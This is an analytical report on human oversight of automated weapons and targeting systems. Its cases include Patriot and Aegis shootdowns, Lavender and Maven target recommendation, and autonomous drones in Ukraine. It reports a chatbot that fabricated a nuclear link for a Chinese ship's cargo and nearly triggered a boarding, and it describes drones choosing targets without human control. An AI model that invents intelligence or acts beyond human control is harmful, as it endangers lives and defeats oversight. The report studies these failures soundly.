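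Accounts differ on how much control people had. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from the research centre CSET, say that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the launch. This fits the British account of the Tornado, in which the crew chose to fire, but Hawley states that the batteries in the F/A-18 case were in automatic mode. If both accounts are right, the Tornado was shot down with a human in the loop and the F/A-18 with humans on the loop.

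### Supervising a machine that is usually right

The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. But the board found that the system's largely automatic procedures, designed for heavy missile attacks, suited this war poorly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile engaged.

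A simple formula shows why that ratio is important. If N friendly aircraft fly, the system wrongly engages a fraction f of them, and it engages E real missiles, then

share of engagements that hit friends = Nf / (Nf + E).

Two wrong engagements in 41,000 sorties make f about one in 20,500. With nine real missiles, those two mistakes were 2 of 11 engagements, or 18%. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, the same two mistakes would have been 0.2% of engagements. A system can therefore identify almost every aircraft correctly and still make a large share of its attacks in error when there are few real missiles.

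Such rare errors make the supervisor's job very difficult. Most crews could serve through the whole war without seeing the software misclassify anything, and each uneventful day gave them more reason to trust it. The board called for more operator control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also wanted the military to repair the encrypted IFF mode, which had performed poorly in many exercises before the war.

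*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of how well the Army had fitted the system to its users, reports that tests before the war had revealed misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and the information did not reach operator training. Hawley traces the shootdowns to decisions made years earlier. Designers automated what they could and left the rest to operators, a practice Bainbridge had warned about, without finding out whether people could do it. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army reduced the crews' training and experience. It drilled them in routines and often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions.

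Hawley had warned in a 1992 paper about using Patriot's automatic mode. The Army had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few friendly aircraft to confuse with targets. Patriot worked in crowded airspace, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

He concludes that people are poor at staying vigilant for long periods and at keeping up the understanding they need to step in at the right moment. He argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, and he is no longer sure what training would be adequate. US rules required "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined it, and developers could claim to meet the requirement by placing a person at the console.

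Hawley does not want to abandon automation, because operators who insist on approving every shot could be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack. Tighter control also has risks. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence, although a ballistic missile might arrive before permission did. This effectively took Patriot out of combat. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the restriction caused the coalition no losses.

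The decision also depends on how many people each mistake could kill. The MIT slides suggest that missing a missile could kill thousands, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. The calculation used for sending an aircraft on a coastal search also works here. Suppose a missed missile would kill 1,000 people, shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill 10, and the crew has no time to learn more. Firing then minimises expected deaths when the chance that the track is a real missile is above about 1%. If the missile would kill 50 people, the threshold rises to about 17%. A crew that fears a chemical attack may therefore have a defensible reason to fire on weak evidence. But the calculation leaves out the option of waiting, which would probably have saved the Tornado. Giving a crew a few extra seconds or a second source of information helps more than telling them to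 be careful.

The Army later warned crews that the system could be wrong and taught them how to question its classifications. It also added oversight to firing decisions. By 2017, however, it had not substantially lengthened training, and Hawley reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. He recommended training crews on difficult cases so that they could learn when to trust the system. He also recommended testing prototypes with skilled operators while designers could still change them.

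### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

In the Patriot shootdowns the software gave people wrong information, but in July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes misread correct information. The ship carried Aegis, a Navy system of radar, computers and missiles that can track many aircraft at once.

On the morning of 3 July, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Aegis tracked the airliner climbing along its route and recorded a civilian transponder code. A sailor also reported a military code, which led the crew to suspect an F-14 fighter. The Navy's investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, thought the sailor's equipment had probably picked up another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

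The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another US ship, the Stark, a year earlier. Vincennes sent radio warnings on military and civilian emergency frequencies and received no reply. Crew members then reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the ship's recordings showed that it had been climbing throughout. The captain fired roughly four minutes after learning of the aircraft as a possible threat. Two missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard.

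The display made this mistake easier. It showed altitude as a number on a small readout but not whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to remember earlier values and compare them during a gun battle. Fogarty's investigators thought stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how the crew read the data.

A change of track number may also explain the false reports. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number, and the old number later belonged to a different aircraft, which was descending far away. Someone who asked about the old number could have received correct information about that other aircraft. Nobody has established that this caused the false reports. If it did, the failure lay as much in the connection between the people and the machine as in the people.

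Either way, accurate sensors were not enough, because someone also had to find the right fact on the display and convince the captain of it in time. The commander of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, later wrote that he had judged the aircraft not to be a threat, but this better assessment did not change the decision on Vincennes.

### Comparing Army and Navy practice

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compared the two systems because their machinery is so similar. Both can leave identification to people, identify tracks automatically, recommend targets, or fire on their own unless someone intervenes. The two services differed in how they used them.

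Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy assigned several officers and sailors to identify an aircraft, even when Aegis could do so alone, and warned them in its training manual that IFF equipment might be faulty. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe the Army's practice as a bias towards the system and the Navy's as a bias towards the human. They conclude that an organisation's training and rules can make automation bias more or less likely, but that neither approach prevents accidents.

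The Navy's scepticism had limits, because the same manual told crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if they were short of time and had no correct IFF reply. A crew following that rule could have fired on the Tornado too. Doubting a machine is useful only if the crew has another way to identify the contact or can act safely without identifying it.

The comparison cannot establish which service was safer. It covers a few disasters, gives no error rate for either system, and involves different conditions, with ships in a narrow strait and batteries under missile attack. But it does show that more human judgement is not enough to prevent such disasters, since the Navy already had more of it in the process and still destroyed an airliner.

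Aegis was involved in another accident on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. No one in either crew was killed or seriously injured. The ship had entered the area four days earlier, during a long campaign of attacks by Houthi forces from Yemen. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the IFF system and the data link between ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks, and that the strike group had done little about the IFF faults.

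Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the crew did not clearly understand which identification functions were working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage shortly before the accident so that a helicopter could land. The U.S. Navy attributed the accident to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, which means speaking up when a colleague's decision seems wrong.

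The Gettysburg case shares one feature with the Tornado case 21 years earlier. In both, a friendly aircraft depended on an identification system that was not working properly, and the people deciding whether to fire did not know enough about the fault. Operators need to know which parts of a system are working that day before they can calibrate their trust in it. They cannot do this if the display shows a symbol that implies certainty and hides the fact that a data link has failed.

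### A machine that corrects the pilot

Fitts and his colleagues proposed in 1951 that machines should monitor people. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16 fighters in 2014, does this for one kind of error. Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in a task or unconscious after a hard turn, and an alarm does not help a pilot who is unconscious.

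The system works in five steps:

1. It finds the aircraft's position on a digital map of the terrain.
2. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began now.
3. It does nothing as long as that path clears the ground by a safe margin.
4. When the margin is about to disappear, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.
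5. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, it returns control to the pilot.

The pilot can override an automatic recovery at any time with a switch on the control stick. The designers required the system first to do no harm, then to avoid impeding the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. An automatic recovery during an attack or a dogfight could endanger the pilot, and pilots who were interrupted in this way would turn the system off.

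The late intervention is what makes the system acceptable, as a simplified calculation shows. An aircraft diving at speed v and angle γ, which takes t seconds to roll upright and then pulls up with a net acceleration a, loses a height of

h = v t sin γ + v²(1 − cos γ) / a.

An aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres a second loses about 720 metres while recovering, if it takes 1.5 seconds to roll and then pulls up with a net acceleration of 40 metres per second squared. An automatic system can wait until the aircraft is just above that height, about four seconds from the ground. A warning system that gives the pilot three seconds to notice and react must sound at about 1,250 metres. Many pilots who dive on purpose will still be in full control at that height and will find the warning a nuisance. Because the automatic system doesn't have to allow time for the pilot to react, it can wait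 until almost no pilot would still choose to continue the dive.

An Air Force video released in 2016 shows Auto GCAS saving a student pilot over Arizona. He lost consciousness during a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity, and his aircraft dropped into a steep supersonic dive. His instructor radioed him to recover. The system rolled the aircraft and began to pull up before the student could take over.

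According to public counts, by the early 2020s the system had saved about a dozen F-16s and slightly more pilots, since some F-16s carry two people. Counting a save requires judging whether the aircraft would have crashed without the system. That is easy when the pilot was unconscious, but a conscious pilot might have pulled up in the last second.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, examined whether test pilots trusted a system that could take the controls from them. The pilots' trust depended on the absence of nuisance activations, a recovery that resembled what a pilot would do, and training that demonstrated the system's reliability.

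Ho and colleagues (2017) then interviewed operational F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. The pilots generally trusted Auto-GCAS, and reports of lives saved strengthened that trust, but they kept what the researchers called a healthy scepticism. They tended to blame faults on hardware and did not think that an activation damaged a pilot's reputation. The researchers thought pilots might fly differently because the display warns them when a recovery is approaching. A pilot who used that warning to judge how low to fly would be using the system in a way its designers did not intend.

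The pilots' lives depended on the machine, but the studies measured their opinions of it more than their reliance on it. Pilots who choose to fly fighters may also differ from other operators.

### When the machine or the person should have the last word

| | Tornado | F/A-18 | Iran Air 655 | Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act | About one minute | A few minutes at most | About four minutes | A few seconds |
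| Independent information | Little, because communications were poor | Disputed; the Army board thought there was enough to abort | Correct altitude on the ship's consoles, and another ship's assessment | A terrain map and navigation data, which do not depend on the pilot's senses |
| Clarity of the failure | Hidden by a plausible track and a silent transponder | Hidden by a false track and a forgotten mode | Visible only by comparing successive altitudes | The predicted path meets the ground |
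| Cost of a false alarm | Two friendly airmen | One friendly pilot | 290 civilians | Usually an interrupted manoeuvre |

Time alone does not explain the outcomes. The Vincennes crew had about four times as long to decide as the crew that shot down the Tornado and made a worse mistake, while Auto GCAS succeeds in seconds. Extra time helps people only when they can use it to get information that their first impression has not already influenced.

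Auto GCAS has an unusually easy problem because the ground does not move, whereas an enemy can move, imitate a friendly aircraft and learn how the software works. A mistaken recovery can also usually be reversed, but a missile launch can be reversed only in the seconds before impact. The system's success therefore supports automatic protection where the danger is easy to define and a false alarm does little harm, but it gives little support to automatic firing.

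The cases suggest a different division of authority in air defence. Software could block a launch when a track matches a known friendly flight, or when the launcher's mode conflicts with the commander's latest order. Wrongly blocking a launch would do little harm on a quiet day but could be disastrous during a missile attack, so the crew would need a quick way to override the block. This is an inference, since none of the cases included such a block.

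Relying on the machine also removes a safeguard that engineers have traditionally assumed. Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, note that aviation authorities count on the pilot to deal with risks that testing has missed. They cite a review by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that performance fell most after a failure when the automation had been doing the most. With Auto GCAS, the pilot stays in charge until the last seconds and keeps practising, so if the system fails, the pilot still has an ordinary F-16. When Patriot's automatic mode failed, its operators had to take over a task they had rarely performed.

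### What accident records leave out

Investigators study crashes and shootdowns closely, but crews rarely record when someone notices a false track and holds fire. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of human operators in air defence, examines Iran Air 655, the Patriot shootdowns and the airliners destroyed over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. All these cases ended in disaster, so they can show how oversight fails but not how often it fails.

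Accident records leave out the errors that crews catch, so they can't show how often oversight works. If Patriot's software had produced 100 false tracks in 2003 and crews had rejected 98 of them, the record would contain two shootdowns and make the crews look ineffective. It would look the same if there had been only two false tracks and the crews had caught neither. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in the 1991 war, but there is no count of them. A count could make the crews' oversight look better or worse, because some close calls end well through human judgement and others through luck.

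The record for Auto GCAS, by contrast, favours successes. Its developers have good reason to publicise aircraft saved, and flight data make these cases easy to confirm. A fair assessment would also require the Air Force to publish how often the system interrupted pilots unnecessarily and how many equipped F-16s still hit the ground.

These accidents also involved an older kind of AI, which follows rules that people wrote and which *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) calls "first wave". Investigators could identify the rule that led Patriot to classify a Tornado aircraft as a missile. Software that has learned from data may have no single rule to find, so a complete log of its recommendations, including those that operators rejected, is more important than it was for Patriot.

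## What has human oversight amounted to in recent wars?

In Gaza and Iran, software recommended targets and people decided whether to attack them. In Ukraine, both sides have also used drones that follow a target without an operator's help and, in a few reported cases, select the target as well. People can reject a recommendation before anyone fires, but nobody can correct a drone once it is flying without a radio link, so people have to exercise all their control before launch.

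Most of the evidence comes from anonymous insiders, manufacturers and officials of countries at war. These sources may have reasons to make human control look stronger or weaker than it was.

### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine described a system called Lavender, which rated how likely residents of Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The magazine relied on six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. They said staff often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites the magazine's finding that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp", although the system made errors as much as 10% of the time.

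At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. If 10% of the people were marked wrongly, 3,700 people did not belong on the list. That number is rough because the error rate came from a check of a few hundred names.

The officers also said Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers and people who shared a militant's name. Most of these people were men, so checking that the target was male would not have caught most of these errors. Their account suggests that such a check misses almost all of the machine's errors, however carefully staff carry it out.

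The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the system as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence sources, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The officers' account could be accurate even if that rule existed, because the rule does not show how long analysts spent on each name. Time-stamped approval records would show this.

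An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security outlet, says people have already seen rubber-stamping in Gaza. It gives no separate evidence, so it does not confirm the magazine's account.

### A thousand targets in a day

US Central Command claimed that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran in early 2026, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. Keating cites a Bloomberg report that Palantir's command software, the Maven Smart System, made the barrage possible. *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, quotes Admiral Brad Cooper as saying that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets. Cooper insisted that humans approved the strike on the Iranian school.

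A rate of a thousand strikes in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, does not show how long anyone spent reviewing each target, because planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war and many people can review targets at once. Neither Central Command's figure nor Cooper's statement includes the information an outsider would need to judge the quality of the review: when each target was added to the list, who last examined the evidence for it and how many proposed targets people rejected.

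One of the first day's targets was an elementary school in Minab. Keating puts the death toll at more than 150, mostly children, and Particle.news puts it at about 175 to 180. The likely cause was outdated data. Particle.news, citing CNN, reports that a Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the building as a military site. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying one target as a school.

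An officer who checked the target against the old database entry would have found nothing wrong, even with more time. A recent photograph of the playground, or the missed note, could have stopped the attack. Keating reports that Palantir responded by upgrading Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before it recommends a target. This will help only if the review includes newer evidence.

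Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's work on AI, put the responsibility on people, telling the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, The Decoder reports. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the job. If he is right, the military adopted software that produces targets faster when it was already short of people trained to check them.

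### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false report that an analyst had produced with AI. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed the incident for CNN in September. They relied on four anonymous sources. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the sequence of events in their account:

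1. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, supplied intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. An analyst at Special Operations Command put this intelligence into a chatbot.
3. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly linked the cargo to a nuclear weapons programme.
4. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, then circulated it.
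5. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were in the air.
6. Shortly before the boarding, officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The Pentagon did not comment.

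People caught this error, so oversight worked. But CNN's sources did not name the officials or explain what made them look again, and TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through. If the closer look was a routine step before any boarding, it would probably catch a similar report in future, but the next false report may get through if this one was caught only because an officer happened to be suspicious.

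The people who received the report seem to have had no reason to doubt it, because the analyst had put a chatbot's guess into a format that officers normally trust. A line stating that a chatbot had identified the cargo, with the manifest attached, would have let any recipient question the claim much earlier. Lack of time was probably not the main problem, since preparing a boarding and launching aircraft takes far longer than the minute the Patriot crew had to judge the Tornado.

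Keating says the incident appears to be a textbook case of automation bias. That is plausible, but TechRadar notes that it is unclear whether the analyst knew the chatbot had introduced a wrong interpretation. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs wargames at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

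Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of CNN's story, adds that one source knew of other cases in which such tools had invented information. Several sources thought young analysts were especially likely to trust the tools. These impressions aren't backed by counts, but the scale of use makes them worrying. According to TechRadar, more than 1.3 million people used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service in five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. Even one serious false report per million prompts would mean dozens of them.

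The checks vary between organisations. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that the US government has no single set of standards for verifying what these tools produce. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* quotes a source familiar with military policy as saying there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or attacks on friendly forces.

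### Drones that finish an attack alone

Jamming often cuts the link to a drone in the last part of its flight, when it is low and close to the enemy's transmitters. Terminal guidance lets the drone finish the attack anyway. The operator finds a target in the drone's video and marks it. Software then follows that object and steers the drone towards it, even if the operator loses the video. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) reports that until the summer of 2026, terminal guidance was the only way either side had used machine vision on a large scale.

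With terminal guidance, the operator is in the loop for the choice of target and has as much time to decide as the video link allows. Once the link fails, the operator can no longer call off the attack, so the human check covers only what the operator could see at lock-on. A drone that locks on from 500 metres at 100 kilometres an hour flies for another 18 seconds, long enough for a civilian to walk up to the vehicle it is following. The software may also lose the marked vehicle and follow a similar one beside it.

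Drones that choose their own targets depend on decisions people make before launch. In a report that emerged on 10 June 2026, Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy claimed that Ukrainian forces had sent ten AI-controlled "Terminator" drones to find and attack targets with no human in the loop. According to Homeland Security Newswire's account of the claim, the drones lost or gave up their communications link, identified targets with onboard software, and reportedly killed Russian soldiers.

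This claim comes from a developer who has an interest in promoting this kind of product. The account includes no video, no statement from the unit involved and no independent count of what the drones hit. It also leaves unclear whether the Russians jammed the link or the Ukrainians cut it on purpose, giving up supervision they could have kept.

The June attack may not have been the first. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports this claim and his statement that Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in Crimea. A former minister is a better source than a manufacturer for what an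 army did, but "autonomous mode" is vague and could include drones that finished an attack after an operator had chosen the target.

### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had been choosing its own target. According to the reconstruction by Ukrainian officials and experts, summarised in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, Russian operators directed the drone to the petrol station and left its software to choose what to hit there, probably propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded before it reached the target.

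The parts of this account rest on different evidence:

| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A drone killed three people near the petrol station | Deaths and named victims | Confirmed |
| Molniya drones carried Nvidia Jetson Orin computers | Reporters photographed the computers in two drones, and Nvidia recognised the model | Confirmed for those two drones |
| The drones had no antenna for an operator and sent no radio signals | Ukrainian investigators and air defence officials | Claimed by one side |
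| The software could recognise and attack certain kinds of object | Ukrainian experts read the unencrypted code | Claimed by one side |
| The fatal drone was choosing its own target | The claims above, taken together | Inferred |

Radio silence is weak evidence on its own, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates is silent too. The code is much stronger evidence, since a drone has little use for a list of objects to attack unless it selects among them. But the code shows only what the drone could do, and the drone could have hit the building before its software selected a target. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the New York Times article, although the investigators said they had examined it.

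Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians while using fully autonomous targeting. By the Ukrainians' own account, though, the deaths came from a navigation failure, not from the software mistaking people for propane tanks. An operator with a working video link might have steered around the building, but keeping a person in control until the last second would not have corrected the Russian operators' earlier decision to attack a petrol station in a city.

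Defenders have started to exploit the software's weaknesses. According to Tom's Hardware, Zaporizhzhia's defences include plastic sheeting set at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, and about 240 miles of anti-drone netting. If the sheeting works, a drone may miss the tanks or target something else nearby, and nobody will be able to redirect it.

### When approval becomes nominal

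The Cipher Brief argues that a human can remain in the loop but lose real control when software proposes more targets than people can examine, or when an engagement moves faster than people can react. Its main example is Avengers, a Ukrainian system that analyses drone and camera video and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People still confirm the targets, allocate ammunition and manage the risk of escalation. The article asks when tired analysts begin to approve recommendations they cannot evaluate.

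A force could probably spare enough people to review that volume. At 45 seconds each, as in the coastline example, four people working full time could examine all 12,000, but only if they had no other duties and no difficult cases. Avengers therefore shows that approval in Ukraine could be nominal, but not that it has been. To show that, the article would need to report the number of reviewers, the time they spend and how often they refuse approval.

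The reported failures elsewhere had causes besides volume. In Gaza, according to the officers, staff checked something that had little to do with whether the target was a militant. In Minab, old data appears to have caused errors by both the software and the people. With the ship, a single report nearly led to a military operation. More time would have helped in all three cases only if people had used it to look at different evidence.

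The time available for human review also depends on who sets the pace. When dozens of drones are approaching a city, the enemy decides how quickly the defenders must act. An army choosing whom to bomb largely sets its own pace, and can attack fewer targets or assign more reviewers. Israel's military could have spent five minutes on each of 37,000 names in about 3,100 hours of work, or two months for ten people. Commanders may have had military reasons not to wait, but they chose to keep the reviews short and were not forced to by the limits of the human mind.

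Keating recalls the best-known case of a person resisting a machine under pressure. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had only minutes to assess a computer warning of an American missile launch. He judged it false and did not report an attack to his superiors. His example shows that a person can overrule a machine in that time, but we cannot tell from one case how many other officers would have done the same.

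### The case for more autonomy

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that insisting on human control also leads to deaths. The Cipher Brief reports that a Russian drone unit called Rubicon has hunted Ukrainian drone operators since 2024, and that one brigade lost up to 70% of its operators in a single week. Wounded soldiers may wait one to three days for evacuation. Many front-line units are at only 50% to 60% of full strength. Fedorov said Ukraine needed to remove drone operators from the battlefield.

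Much of this protection comes from keeping people at a distance, which does not require machines to choose targets. The article describes a group of armed ground robots that held front-line positions for 45 days in late 2025 while soldiers controlled them remotely from safe locations. Fedorov similarly aimed first to let operators fly drones from anywhere in the country, with full autonomy as a later goal.

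Jamming is a stronger argument for autonomy, because it can cut the link between a drone and its operator. Both armies have partly avoided this problem by controlling drones through long fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming cannot affect. But the cables limit range and can snag or break. On long flights through heavy jamming, a drone that can navigate and find its target by itself may be the only kind that arrives.

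The argument for letting weapons attack without human approval of each target is strongest for defensive weapons. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor detects and destroys incoming drones without a person approving each attack. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could cause more military and civilian deaths than supervised autonomy would. An interceptor that wrongly attacks a small drone usually destroys only a machine, so its errors are less serious than those of a drone that hunts soldiers, as long as crewed friendly aircraft stay out of the area.

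Supporters also suggest that autonomous weapons may strike more accurately, which combines two abilities, identifying the right object and hitting it. In an invented example, a force launches 100 drones into heavy jamming. An operator chooses the right object 95% of the time, and the software does so 80% of the time. The link lasts until impact for 30 of the drones, and until lock-on for 70. Every drone that attacks hits the object it was aimed at.

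| Who chooses and who steers | Right objects hit | Wrong objects hit |
|---|---|---|
| Operator does both | 28.5 | 1.5 |
| Operator chooses, software finishes | 66.5 | 3.5 |
| Software does both | 80 | 20 |

Full autonomy hits nearly three times as many targets as manual control, but also 13 times as many wrong objects. With terminal guidance, the force could get the same 80 correct hits by launching about 120 drones instead of 100, and would hit about four wrong objects instead of 20. The Cipher Brief gives a price of as little as $400 for a one-way attack drone, so the extra 20 would cost about $8,000, or somewhat more with the software for terminal guidance. That is a small price for avoiding 16 wrong attacks, although operators would be exposed to danger for longer.

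The comparison changes if the link always fails before lock-on, because terminal guidance is then impossible. It also changes if the software identifies targets better than operators do, which may happen as the software improves and operators tire. The reports from Ukraine do not establish that this has happened, because they describe autonomous drones that reached and attacked targets but do not compare how often the drones and human operators chose the wrong ones.

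### The missing figures

None of these accounts of Lavender, Maven, Avengers or autonomous drones includes a log of what the software recommended and what people did in response. They don't report how often people rejected a recommendation, or compare errors with and without human review. The closest figure is Lavender's reported 10% error rate, which applies to the machine's list before anyone reviewed it.

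A rejection rate alone would not show whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations, because they can also reject correct ones. To find out, someone has to investigate a sample of both the approved and the rejected targets afterwards, using evidence that neither the software nor the reviewers had.

An army can collect such records for a system like Maven or Avengers, because the recommendations and approvals pass through its own computers. For a drone without a communications link, the army can record what the operators loaded before launch but may never learn what the software detected or selected, because the explosion usually destroys the drone's memory. Some of the best evidence on the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia comes from those that failed to explode, and these may not have behaved like the ones that did.

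## How do armed forces test for trust and assign responsibility?

Armed forces publish few records of how people oversee machines in war, so a commander deciding whether to use one depends mainly on earlier tests. Engineers can organise those tests in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The method comes from safety engineering and computer security. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, Tate (2021) explained how to use it for AI and autonomous systems. He wrote for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government.

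### From claim to evidence

Tate calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

- When people use it correctly, it dependably does its job well.
- When people use it correctly, it dependably avoids doing anything undesirable.
- The people it is meant to work with dependably use it correctly.

The last condition includes the operator in the test, as the 2016 Australian definition does. Tate gives the example of a self-driving car that sometimes needs its driver to act suddenly after hours of boredom. Such a car cannot be trustworthy, however good its sensors are, because its driver has the same problem as a Patriot crew on a quiet shift.

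His other example is medical imaging software that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments. In clinics, it raised costs without improving detection, and some patients fared worse. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. A military trial may therefore also overstate how well a system works if its supervisors know that an examiner is watching.

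A system can be trustworthy before anyone has good evidence that it is. Tate calls a system assured only when the authorities who control it have enough justified confidence to permit its use in specified conditions. Early civil engineers often found it easier to build a bridge than to work out how much weight it would bear, and he thinks machine learning is at a similar stage.

To build an assurance case, engineers start with a claim about what the system will do and where. They then argue that this claim holds if several smaller claims hold, and repeat the process until a test, an analysis or a record can support each small claim. How much evidence they need depends on who has to be convinced and how much harm a mistake could do. They also need a new case for each decision, since evidence that justifies driving a vehicle on a test range may not justify sending it to war.

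Different people need different evidence to trust a system. A commander needs to know how the unit will perform, while an operator needs training and a display that lead them to rely on the system sensibly. When American Airlines brought back the Boeing 737 Max, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. This may have reassured passengers, but it was irrelevant to regulators.

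Tate therefore objects to the common advice to "build in" trust. A watchmaker can build accuracy into a watch alone, but designers usually need trial and error with real users to learn how those users will rely on a machine. Designers also have to start early, because later changes to training or displays generally cannot fix a poor division of work between the person and the software.

### A case for a supply lorry and its supervisor

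Suppose an army wants uncrewed lorries to carry supplies past a village. Each lorry brakes automatically for anything it recognises as a person. When it detects an object it cannot identify, it sends an image to a supervisor and keeps driving, so that an enemy cannot halt the convoy by leaving boxes in the road. The supervisor watches four lorries and can stop any of them. The numbers in this example are invented.

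The main claim is that a lorry will hit someone in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters with people in its path when it travels on this road in daylight, at up to 8 metres a second (29 km/h), with a trained supervisor.

| Smaller claim | Why it should hold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The lorry delivers its load | It can follow the road in the expected weather and under jamming | Driving trials, some with jammed radio and satellite navigation |
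| The lorry fails to recognise at most 1 in 100 people | The developers trained it on the clothing, postures and light it will meet | Staged encounters and recordings from similar roads |
| The supervisor misses at most 1 in 100 of those people | The image arrives, and the supervisor understands it and reacts in time | Timed trials with trained supervisors, four lorries and full-length shifts |
| Losing the radio link does not endanger people | The lorry stops when it loses the supervisor's signal | Trials in which testers cut the link at awkward moments |

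The claims affect one another. If the lorry stops whenever it loses the link, an enemy can halt the convoy by jamming the link, so the safety measure weakens the claim about deliveries. Tate argues that safety, cybersecurity and effectiveness are too closely connected in autonomous systems for separate specialists to assess each alone, as they could for a simple product such as a toaster.

The supervisor's response time determines how fast the lorry can safely drive. Let D be the distance at which the lorry detects an object, v its speed, t the response time, d the delay on the radio link and a the braking rate. The lorry stops in time if

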